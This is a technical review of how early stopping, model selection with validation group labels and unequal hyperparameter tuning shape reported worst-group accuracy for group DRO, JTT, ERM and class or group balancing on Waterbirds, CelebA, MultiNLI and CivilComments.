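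In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied training without early stopping. They fine-tuned newer image models (ConvNeXt-V2) and BERT until the training loss was very small, which on CelebA took about three times as many gradient steps as usual. They balanced classes rather than groups, by drawing the smaller class more often, giving it more weight in the loss, or deleting examples from the larger class.

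On CelebA and CivilComments, which have the most unequal classes, drawing the smaller class more often and weighting it more heavily each led to what LaBonte and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse, in which worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfits the smallest group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, because each of those examples counts far more than it would without balancing. They did not test this separately, but it is consistent with the repetition counts above.

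Deleting examples avoided the collapse on those two datasets but hurt results on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds shrinks the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues also tested deleting only part of the larger class and then balancing the draws from what remains. This compromise beat all three simpler techniques on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It also made the collapse on CelebA less severe, though deletion alone still did better there.

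Balancing the groups themselves does not prevent worst-group accuracy from falling during training. Zhang ran the corresponding experiment with group labels, using ResNet-50 and BERT and three random seeds. Worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, whether examples from smaller groups were drawn more often or weighted more heavily. On MultiNLI, it collapsed with heavier weighting.

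LaBonte and colleagues add that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. They note that Idrissi and colleagues got good results from class reweighting on the same datasets after extensive tuning with group labels, but suggest that such tuning may be unrealistic. The two papers are compatible, because class reweighting works well when training stops at the right time but is no better than ERM when training runs to the end.

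### Stopping time in methods that infer the groups

JTT trains two models, and its result depends on when each one stops training. On Waterbirds, the first model must train long enough to learn the background but stop before it memorizes the images whose background doesn't match the bird. JTT's final worst-group accuracy there is high when the first model trains for 40 to 60 epochs, and it drops when that stage is much shorter or longer. A first model that fits the training data perfectly makes no mistakes, so the second stage has no examples to repeat and becomes plain ERM.

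JTT's assumption about briefly trained models implies that worst-group accuracy should rise with training. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it did rise for plain ERM between one epoch and convergence, from 6.7 to 60.0 percent on Waterbirds and from 25.0 to 41.1 percent on CelebA. But with class-balanced draws, it can collapse as training continues. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that JTT's assumption may hold only with appropriate class balancing.

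Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, ran a more direct test of early stopping. Their method, GIC, infers the group of each training example. It trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute, using a second dataset in which the correlation between attribute and class is different. Han and Zou used the inferred groups with each of four existing robust training methods: group DRO, subsampling, upsampling (repeating examples from small groups) and Mixup, which blends pairs of examples so that the attribute no longer predicts the class. They ran each method with and without stopping at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

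| Training method, on inferred groups | Waterbirds, no early stopping | Waterbirds, early stopping | CelebA, no early stopping | CelebA, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| Subsampling | 80.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Upsampling | 77.7 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| Mixup | 80.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 89.4 |

These runs used a second dataset with class labels. When that dataset had no class labels, early stopping added between 0.3 points (upsampling on CelebA) and 11.2 points (upsampling on Waterbirds). It helped in all 16 comparisons. The average gain was 6.4 points for group DRO and 3.4 for subsampling, which is consistent with the finding that subsampling depends less on when training stops. The differences between methods are somewhat uncertain because a few subsampling results vary by about three points between runs.

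For group DRO, average test accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 points lower with early stopping in all four cases, so someone watching only the average would have had little reason to stop at those epochs. In their main results table, Han and Zou nevertheless list GIC among the methods that need no group labels, because the table's label column counts only labels used for training.

### How much of the stopping point comes from the labels

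A researcher can fix a stopping rule in advance or choose the epoch afterwards by checking accuracy on labeled validation groups. Sagawa and colleagues did both, so their results can be used to roughly separate the effects of the two. They trained the short runs for a fixed length, and in their main benchmark they chose the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Group DRO, fixed short run | Group DRO, selected with group labels | ERM, fixed short run | ERM, to convergence | ERM, selected with group labels |
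|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 91.4 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 88.9 | 25.0 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| MultiNLI | 77.7 | 77.7 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

For group DRO, training briefly achieves most of the gain from the full search. The search adds a further 5.4 points on Waterbirds, 0.6 on CelebA and nothing on MultiNLI. The size adjustment probably contributes to the Waterbirds gain. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, group DRO barely differs from ERM on two of the three datasets, so early stopping is effectively part of the method in these experiments.

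Stopping after one epoch works very badly for ERM on images. One epoch of Waterbirds in batches of 128 is only 38 gradient steps, so the 79-point gap between group DRO and ERM at that point mostly reflects how little ERM had learned. A fairer comparison without epoch selection is between group DRO's short run and ERM trained to convergence, as was common practice for image models. The gaps are then 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, compared with 28, 41 and 11 when both models are selected using group labels. In these experiments, therefore, group DRO's advantage over ERM does not come from choosing the epoch with validation labels.

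Group labels may still have influenced the "fixed" training lengths. Sagawa and colleagues don't explain how they chose one epoch for images, and they may have looked at worst-group accuracy first. MultiNLI provides the clearest comparison because its three epochs came from the original recommendation for BERT, which didn't consider groups. Group DRO gained 11.7 points over ERM on MultiNLI.

Anyone who can run group DRO already has group labels and can set aside some labeled examples to choose the stopping epoch. This takes a few of the rare examples out of training, which matters when there are only 56. Researchers using ERM, JTT, GIC or class balancing have no such labels to set aside, and no single stopping rule works for all of these methods. Plain ERM on Waterbirds improves with long training, class reweighting on CelebA collapses with it, and JTT's first model needed 60 epochs on one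 of these datasets and one epoch on the other. Using validation groups to choose when to stop these methods adds group information that training did not have. In Han and Zou's experiments, that information raised worst-group accuracy by about five points on average.

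## What happens when selection uses no group labels

The most direct way to measure what validation group labels contribute is to train one set of candidate models and select from it twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. Since the candidates are the same, any difference in test accuracy comes from the selection rule. Liu et al. and Idrissi et al. both ran this test, and every method they tried lost at least 10 points of worst-group accuracy when they selected by average accuracy. JTT lost enough to fall behind ERM, while Group DRO lost about as much as ERM and so stayed ahead of it.

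### Three methods that train without group labels

Liu and colleagues compared the two selection rules for JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO. Under average selection, these methods use no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst-group selection | Waterbirds, average selection | Change | CelebA, worst-group selection | CelebA, average selection | Change |
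|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | −24.2 | 81.1 | 40.6 | −40.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | −33.9 | 77.2 | 24.4 | −52.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | −13.9 | 64.4 | 36.1 | −28.3 |

JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls by half when the model is selected without group labels. LfF beats CVaR DRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA when selection uses group labels, but trails it by 18 and 12 points when it doesn't. JTT's lead over CVaR DRO shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.5 on Waterbirds and from 16.7 to 4.5 on CelebA, so most of the difference between these two methods appears only when group labels are used to select the model.

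All three methods also score below ERM in the same paper, which reached 72.6 on Waterbirds and 47.2 on CelebA. That comparison favors ERM, because Liu and colleagues selected it with group labels and did not report an ERM model selected by average accuracy. A rough substitute is the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings, which scored 60.0 and 41.1. JTT's scores of 62.5 and 40.6 are close to those. The numbers come from different papers, but they suggest that JTT has little or no advantage over ordinary training when it is selected by average accuracy.

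Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs of training. Under those conditions, extra weight on rare examples stops making much difference. In JTT, the weaker penalty probably also hurts in a second way, because both models share it and a less regularized first model misclassifies fewer training examples, leaving fewer to repeat when training the second.

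A more basic problem, described in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), is that high-loss examples may belong to a rare group but may also be unusually complex or mislabeled, and a method that uses only the loss cannot distinguish these cases. The paper's remedy is to let the method give extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple function of the features can pick out, such as all images with a certain background. How well high loss matches the worst group also varies a lot. With settings chosen using group labels, CVaR DRO's high-loss set on Waterbirds sometimes included as few as 20 percent of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's set of misclassified examples included nearly 90 percent. On CelebA, CVaR DRO's set included 13 percent of the blond men and JTT's nearly 95 percent. Validation group labels can show which settings put the weight on images from the worst group.

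What we can learn from the Waterbirds losses about balanced validation data depends on which average Liu and colleagues used. Their ERM model scored 99.3 percent on landbirds on land, 96.3 on waterbirds on water, 73.3 on landbirds on water and 72.6 on waterbirds on land. Weighting these scores by the groups' shares of the balanced test set gives an average of 85.9 percent. Weighting them by the groups' shares of the training set gives 97.3, the average the paper reports. If Liu and colleagues computed the validation average in the same way, balancing the validation set offered no protection against the losses.

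### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues ran the test on all four benchmarks, included both ERM and group DRO, and published each method's loss as a mean over the four datasets. The table shows each method's label-selected score minus this loss and is sorted by the result.

| Method | Worst-group selection | Loss | Average selection | Lead over ERM, worst-group selection | Lead over ERM, average selection |
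|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 | +5.3 | +10.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 | +7.0 | +7.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 | +4.9 | +3.3 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 | | |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 | −3.9 | −12.7 |

The mean drop is 16.5 points. Even the smallest drop, 10.4 points for group subsampling, is larger than the 7.0-point gap between group DRO and ERM under worst-group selection.

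The ranking changes in three places. Group subsampling passes group DRO, class reweighting passes group reweighting, and JTT drops below ERM. The gap between the best and worst methods also grows, from 10.9 points with group labels to 23.2 without them. The choice of training method therefore matters more without group labels, although a researcher who lacks them can't tell which method is doing well.

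Of the four methods that need no group labels in training, class reweighting does best under average selection. It beats ERM by 5.2 points and comes within 2.5 points of group DRO.

JTT could score below ERM because its search range left out plain ERM. For JTT's first model, Idrissi and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds and 1, 5 and 10 on CelebA. These ranges include the values Liu and colleagues had selected with group labels, so JTT's score of 54.4 still benefits from their labeled validation data. A practitioner who had to guess the range could do worse.

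Group subsampling loses the least, but its 10.4-point loss is still surprising because the method hardly depends on early stopping or a strong penalty. Something else must go wrong under average selection. The learning rate is a likely cause, since Idrissi and colleagues found that the methods were most sensitive to it.

All seven methods lose more from selection by average accuracy than from weak regularization. ERM scores 64.1 when it trains to the end with little regularization and group labels are used to choose only the learning rate and batch size. It scores 57.9 when average accuracy is used to choose every setting. Stopping time matters a great deal, but group labels also help in choosing the other settings.

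Idrissi and colleagues also compared each method's five best settings. For methods that train with group labels, worst-group accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points among those five, so they concluded that these methods are less sensitive to hyperparameters. This is true among the best settings, but group reweighting still loses 17.2 points when settings are selected by average accuracy, presumably because the selected settings are well outside the top five.

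### Splitting the gain between selection and objective

The ERM and group DRO results form a two-by-two table, with training objectives as rows and selection rules as columns.

| | Average selection | Worst-group selection | Gain from selection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9 | 73.5 | 15.6 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | 80.5 | 14.9 |
| Gain from group DRO | 7.7 | 7.0 | |

Suppose a paper compared label-selected group DRO with an ERM model that someone had selected by average accuracy. The gain would be 80.5 − 57.9, or 22.6 points. There are two ways to split it, depending on which change comes first:

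$$22.6 = \underbrace{15.6}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{7.0}_{\text{objective}} = \underbrace{7.7}_{\text{objective}} + \underbrace{14.9}_{\text{selection}}$$

Either way, about 15 points of the apparent gain come from the selection labels and about 7 from the objective, so selection accounts for roughly two thirds of it.

A comparison within one column gives a different picture. Group DRO leads ERM by 7.0 points when group labels choose both models and by 7.7 when average accuracy chooses both. **The selection labels explain much of the level that each method reaches, but in this study they do not explain group DRO's lead over an equally selected ERM.**

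Sagawa and colleagues selected ERM and group DRO by the same rule, so their gains of 10 to 40 points correspond to a comparison within a column. It would be wrong to say that two thirds of those gains come from selection. (Two models can share a selection rule and still differ in how thoroughly someone tuned them, which is a separate problem.)

JTT's gain is harder to divide between method and selection. JTT selected with group labels beats ERM selected by average accuracy by 16.2 points. If selection changes first, it adds 15.6 points and JTT adds 0.6. If the method changes first, JTT loses 3.5 points and selection then adds 19.7. JTT doesn't contribute much in either order, and it helps only when group labels are used for selection.

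Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training. The table partly supports this, since ERM with group-labeled validation data (73.5) beats group DRO with group-labeled training data and selection by average accuracy (65.6). But hardly anyone needs to choose between those two, because part of a group-labeled training set can be held out for validation. The comparison is more useful to someone who has no group labels yet and is deciding which examples to label first.

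It isn't clear why group DRO keeps its lead. If selecting by average accuracy favors long training and weak regularization, as it did for Liu and colleagues, the lead should have shrunk, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' converged runs on CelebA and MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues do not report which settings they selected by average accuracy. Their text models may not have trained long enough for the lead to disappear.

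### What the four-dataset means could hide

Under worst-group selection, group DRO leads ERM by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA, 8.6 on CivilComments and 10.4 on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds lead is smaller than the 3.4-point standard deviation across group DRO's runs on that dataset.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does well on MultiNLI because the spurious association there is mild. Balancing the groups removes the association completely but discards or underuses much of the data, whereas group DRO can correct for it more gently.

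No such breakdown exists for average selection, and the mean losses have no standard deviations. The 7.7-point lead could come from similar leads on every dataset, or from a large lead on one and none on another. The two nearly equal means are therefore not evidence that selection leaves the lead unchanged on any particular dataset.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on individual datasets from their benchmark of 12. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy from each training run and compared its worst-group test accuracy with that of the best checkpoint in the run. The table leaves out three datasets whose test data include kinds of examples missing from the training data.

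| Dataset | Task | Mean loss, in points | Largest class share minus smallest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Signs of disease in chest X-rays | 30.9 | 80 |
| MIMICNotes | Mortality from clinical notes | 19.9 | 81 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 18.6 | 70 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 13.7 | 65 |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia in X-rays from two sources | 8.2 | 97 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 7.2 | 54 |
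| MIMIC-CXR | Signs of disease in chest X-rays | 5.1 | 20 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | 3.7 | 0 |
| MetaShift | Cats or dogs | 1.9 | 13 |

The loss in worst-group accuracy tends to be larger where the classes are more unequal in size, which makes sense because the worst group is often part of the small class. CXRMultisite is the exception, probably because many methods scored zero on its worst group regardless of which labels they had, so their accuracy could not fall further.

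These losses are not directly comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues. They cover only the choice of checkpoint within a run, not the choice of hyperparameters. They are also measured against the checkpoint that scores best on the test data, which no validation rule could reliably find, so part of each loss is unrelated to missing group labels. The losses also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points on CelebA and 25 on CheXpert.

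Still, the pattern suggests that the 15-point losses in the two-by-two table come mostly from CelebA and CivilComments and only slightly from MultiNLI. Group DRO's large lead on MultiNLI would then barely shrink when models are selected by average accuracy, which might partly explain why its mean lead hardly changes. The balanced validation set probably makes the loss on Waterbirds smaller than it would be in practice.

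### Group labels in both sets, one set or neither

Yang and colleagues also compared the methods when the spurious attribute was known in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm, picked the best, and reran it with three random seeds.

Three details of the design affect how to read the results:

- When the attribute is unknown in training, methods that need groups use classes instead. "Group DRO" then minimizes the loss of the worst class.
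- When it is unknown in validation, selection goes by worst-class accuracy, which protects small groups better than average accuracy does.
- When it is known in both, selection uses worst-group accuracy on the test data, so those scores are too optimistic.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA and the mean over the four benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues used, computed from the published scores.

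| Method | CelebA, known in both | CelebA, validation only | CelebA, neither | Four-dataset mean, known in both | Four-dataset mean, validation only | Four-dataset mean, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 70.0 | 66.0 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 64.1 | 62.2 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| LfF | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.9 |
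| Group DRO (over classes in the last two situations) | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |

JTT again leads ERM when the validation data have group labels, by about two and a half points, and trails by about five when they don't. Because the search space, code and label-free rule all differ from those of Idrissi and colleagues, this repeated reversal is good evidence that JTT's advantage depends on group-labeled validation data. The CelebA figures alone would be weaker evidence, because JTT's standard deviation there is 11.9 points in the validation-only situation. On CivilComments, where results vary less between runs, JTT falls from 64.3 to 51.0 while ERM stays at 63.2.

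Without group labels, JTT had the highest average accuracy on CelebA of all the algorithms in that comparison, at 95.9 percent, but the lowest worst-group accuracy, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the problem.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, ERM loses less than a point when selection uses no group labels, compared with 15.6 points in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. Part of the reason must be that worst-class accuracy is a better substitute for the labels than average accuracy. Another part may be the narrower search, since labels help less when there is less to choose from. For ERM on images, Yang and colleagues varied only the learning rate, the batch size and the checkpoint, whereas Idrissi and colleagues also varied weight decay over four orders of magnitude. The finding that selection accounts for two thirds of a 22.6-point gain therefore applies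 to selection by average accuracy after a wide search, and the share could be much smaller under another label-free rule.

The results for group DRO are harder to interpret. Its lead over ERM on the four datasets shrinks from 13 points to about 8 and then to about 3 as group labels are removed. In the first step, group DRO loses its training groups and selection also moves from test data to validation data. ERM and JTT don't use group labels in training, so their losses roughly indicate the effect of the change in selection alone. They lose 5 and 4 points on CelebA, so perhaps half of group DRO's 10.5-point drop there comes from losing its training groups.

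Yang and colleagues have no results for group DRO trained with group labels but selected without them, so their study neither supports nor contradicts the finding that group DRO still outperforms ERM when both are selected the same way. The only evidence for that finding is one set of means, each taken over four datasets.

The paper is more optimistic, reporting that removing the validation labels lowers worst-group accuracy by less than 2 percent on average. It contrasts this with an earlier finding, which it credits to Idrissi and colleagues, that worst-group accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when models were selected by average accuracy. Both figures should be read with caution. Of the seven methods Idrissi and colleagues tested, only class subsampling lost more than 20 points, though the mean loss of 16.5 points is about 22 percent of the mean score.

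The 2 percent figure appears to come from an average over all 12 datasets, but three of the columns averaged do not contain worst-group accuracy. For Living17, an image dataset with 17 classes, the summary table lists ERM's average accuracy of 27.7 in the validation-only situation, while its worst-group accuracy was 5.7. For CXRMultisite, the summary lists 50.1, but the detailed results give a worst-group accuracy of zero. On the four standard benchmarks, JTT loses 8.5 points, group DRO over classes and CVaR DRO each lose about 6, and LfF loses 3.5. Worst-class selection does much better than average selection, but most of these methods still need validation group labels.

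### ERM rows in recent results tables

It is easy to compare results across the diagonal of the two-by-two table by accident. The main results table in Jo and colleagues' paper has a column showing which group labels each method uses. It lists validation labels for JTT and for their own method, POTER, and has a dash for ERM. On CelebA, the table reports 47.7 percent for ERM, 81.5 percent for JTT and 90.4 percent for POTER.

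If the dash means that the ERM model was selected by average accuracy, the gaps of 34 and 43 points combine the effect of the method with the effect of selection. But the ERM score is almost identical to the scores that Liu and colleagues (47.2) and Sagawa and colleagues (47.8) obtained with group labels, so this model may have been selected with group labels too. In that case the gaps are fair but the dash is misleading.

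The table is a poor guide for someone without group labels, who might choose JTT over ERM hoping to gain 34 points in worst-group accuracy. JTT reached 40.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when Liu and colleagues selected the model by average accuracy, and it finished 9 points behind ERM when Yang and colleagues selected by worst-class accuracy.

POTER's label-free version lost 1.6 points on Waterbirds, compared with JTT's 24, but that dataset's balanced validation set probably helped. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that POTER depends on validation data that represent the groups well. A similarly small loss on CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced, would be much stronger evidence that POTER can do without group labels.

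## Unequal tuning and weak ERM baselines

Researchers can use the same selection rule and still report very different scores for ERM. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 47.8 percent for ERM and Liu and colleagues reported 47.2 percent, while Idrissi and colleagues reported 79.7 percent. All three fine-tuned ResNet-50 and selected the model by worst-group accuracy on the same labeled validation images, but Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for ERM and the other two teams tried three. A method's reported gain is its score minus ERM's, so any points ERM loses to poor tuning are added to that gain.

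### ERM and group DRO in four papers

The table gives published worst-group test accuracies in percent.

| Paper | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 91.4 (copied) | 47.2 | 88.9 (copied) | 67.9 | 77.7 (copied) |
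| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, selected on test data | 69.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 66.8 | 76.0 |

Between the first paper and the third, group DRO's lead shrinks from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it hardly changes, from 11.3 to 10.4. The mean lead over the three datasets falls from 26.7 points to 6.4.

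Most of the change comes from ERM. On CelebA, ERM gained 31.9 points and group DRO lost 2.0. On Waterbirds, ERM gained 21.8 and group DRO lost 4.3.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ERM fell short of the strong CelebA baseline. It reached 62.6 percent even when they selected the model on the test data, which should inflate the score, and 57.6 percent when they selected it by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. Jo and colleagues still listed the low figure of 47.7 percent for ERM in 2026. A new method could beat that figure by 30 points and still score below the ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues trained.

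Group reweighting is a steadier baseline on the image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 88.0 on Waterbirds, 83.3 on CelebA and 64.8 on MultiNLI, and Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.6, 84.3 and 69.6. Group DRO scored 3.4, 5.6 and 12.9 points higher in the first paper. In the second, it scored 0.5 points lower on Waterbirds but 2.6 points higher on CelebA and 8.4 higher on MultiNLI. Even in the first paper, reweighting with the same training labels achieved more than 85 percent of group DRO's gain over ERM on the two image datasets. MultiNLI is the only one of the three datasets where group DRO clearly improves on reweighting.

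Sagawa and colleagues also showed that if the loss is convex in the parameters, the group DRO solution is a minimizer of the average loss under some fixed weighting of the examples. They constructed a non-convex example where no such weighting exists. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first, and weights based on group size are only a guess at them.

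### The full results with 50 settings per method

The table shows the worst-group test accuracy that Idrissi and colleagues measured for each method's selected setting, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
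| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

The stronger baseline reduces JTT's gain the most. Liu and colleagues reported that JTT beat ERM by 16.2 points on average and closed 75 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO. In this table, it beats ERM by 0.6 points and closes about 9 percent of the gap. ERM's four-dataset mean is 12.2 points higher than in the JTT paper and JTT's is 3.3 points lower, so the better baseline accounts for most of the smaller gain.

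On CivilComments, ERM still clearly trails both JTT (by 6.5 points) and class reweighting (by 6.2 points), and both gaps are several times the standard deviations. Idrissi and colleagues concluded from a significance test that the methods without training group labels all perform similarly, except for class subsampling on CivilComments. That is a fair description of the results on the other three datasets, but not of the gaps between ERM and these two methods on CivilComments.

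Their results tables contain only worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much average accuracy, if any, the strong ERM model lost on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO lost 2.0 points there.

### What each team allowed ERM to try

These are the search spaces for ERM on the image datasets. The penalty row covers both the $\ell_2$ penalty and weight decay.

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
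|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 3 | 3 | 50, at random | 16, at random |
| Penalty | 3 values between 0.0001 and 1 | Same 3 values | 5 values between 0.0001 and 1 | Not searched |
| Learning rate | Fixed for each penalty | Fixed for each penalty | 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 on Waterbirds, 128 on CelebA | 2 to 128 | 64 to 128 |
| Longest run, Waterbirds | 300 epochs | 300 epochs | 360 epochs | 5,000 steps (67 to 133 epochs) |
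| Longest run, CelebA | 50 epochs | 50 epochs | 60 epochs | 30,000 steps (12 to 24 epochs) |

On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues used a single hyperparameter setting and chose only the epoch. Liu and colleagues chose between two optimizers for ERM, and Idrissi and colleagues again drew 50 settings.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to be fair to ERM by using the same selection rule and the same penalties for both methods. They also tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO. They tried the six values of group DRO's size adjustment, $C$, at only one penalty, and said they did this to avoid giving group DRO an advantage. Group DRO therefore had eight settings on each image dataset instead of the 18 in a full grid, while ERM had three.

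The five extra settings can't explain much of the gap. Under a strong penalty, the adjustment added only 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, far less than group DRO's leads of 27.7 and 41.1. On MultiNLI, where the experiments did not use the adjustment, both methods had one setting and group DRO still won by 11.3 points. The comparison is weak, however, because three settings were too few for ERM.

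The imbalance is greater in the JTT paper. On the image datasets, Liu and colleagues gave every method the same three pairs of learning rate and penalty, then also searched each method's own hyperparameters. ERM therefore had three settings, CVaR DRO had nine on Waterbirds and LfF had 15. JTT had nine on Waterbirds for each number of repetitions they tried. On MultiNLI, JTT had 24 settings (two first-stage lengths, three numbers of repetitions and four combinations of optimizers), while ERM had two. The paper discloses these searches in its appendix but not in the main results table.

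Giving every method the same number of trials can disadvantage methods with more hyperparameters. In the study by Idrissi and colleagues, the ERM grid on images has 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 combinations, so 50 trials can cover almost half of it. JTT multiplies that grid by 18, giving 1,890 combinations, of which 50 trials cover less than 3 percent. This limited search may partly explain why JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

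### How the best score rises with the number of trials

A researcher who reports the best of many trials will usually report a higher number than one who reports the best of a few, even if the method is the same. Suppose someone has tried $N$ settings and sorted their validation scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$. A smaller search draws $n$ of these settings at random, with replacement, and keeps the best. The best score is $v_i$ or lower only if all $n$ draws fall among the lowest $i$ settings, which has probability $(i/N)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

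$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* (2019) that researchers report this quantity as a function of the budget.

Suppose five hyperparameter settings have worst-group accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% (invented numbers). If three settings are drawn uniformly at random with replacement, the probabilities that the best of the three has each accuracy are 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 and 61/125, respectively.

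| Number of trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 79.7 |
| 50 | 80.0 |

If one team runs three trials of a method and another runs 50 trials of the same method, their scores will differ by eight points on average. The gap nearly disappears if the first team runs 16 trials. It also depends on how much scores vary between settings. If the five scores ran from 66 to 68 in half-point steps, three trials would give an average of 67.6 and 50 would give 68.0.

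MultiNLI seems to be close to this second case. ERM scored 66.4 there with one setting tried and 67.6 with 50, and the five best settings that Idrissi and colleagues found scored between 65.6 and 67.6. This would explain why group DRO still led on MultiNLI after the larger search.

On CelebA, the settings differ more. The five best ERM settings range from 75.4 to 80.8, and even the lowest is 28 points above the ERM score in the JTT paper, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. A random draw of three of the 50 settings would include at least one of those five about 28 percent of the time, and a draw of 16 would include one about 87 percent of the time.

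Group DRO's five best settings on CelebA differ by only 0.8 points, compared with 5.4 for ERM. On Waterbirds the figures are 1.8 and 6.2. We can't infer much about the other 45 settings from the top five, but these ranges suggest that ERM depends more on a large search, so group DRO's lead should shrink as more settings are tried. Many users will realistically try only a few. Someone who tries two or three standard settings could well see a gap like the one Sagawa and colleagues reported, and needing less tuning is an advantage of group DRO.

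Some of the increase in the best validation score may also be due to chance in a small validation group, and that part does not carry over to the test data.

### Differences other than the number of trials

The formula assumes that both searches draw from the same settings, which was not true for these four teams. All five of the best ERM settings on CelebA in the study by Idrissi and colleagues combined a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 with a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001. Liu and colleagues paired a weight decay of 0.1 on CelebA only with a learning rate of 0.00001, so their ERM search could not have found any of those settings, however many times they repeated it.

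They took their pairs of learning rate and penalty from Sagawa and colleagues, whose appendix is ambiguous about one of them. One sentence assigns CelebA a learning rate of 0.0001 at a penalty of 0.1, the combination that later performed best. But Sagawa and colleagues used 0.00001 in their own experiments with strong penalties, so the sentence probably refers to a penalty of 0.01. If it is correct as written, the borrowed pairs included almost the same setting that Idrissi and colleagues used but gave a far worse result, and something other than the search would have to explain the difference.

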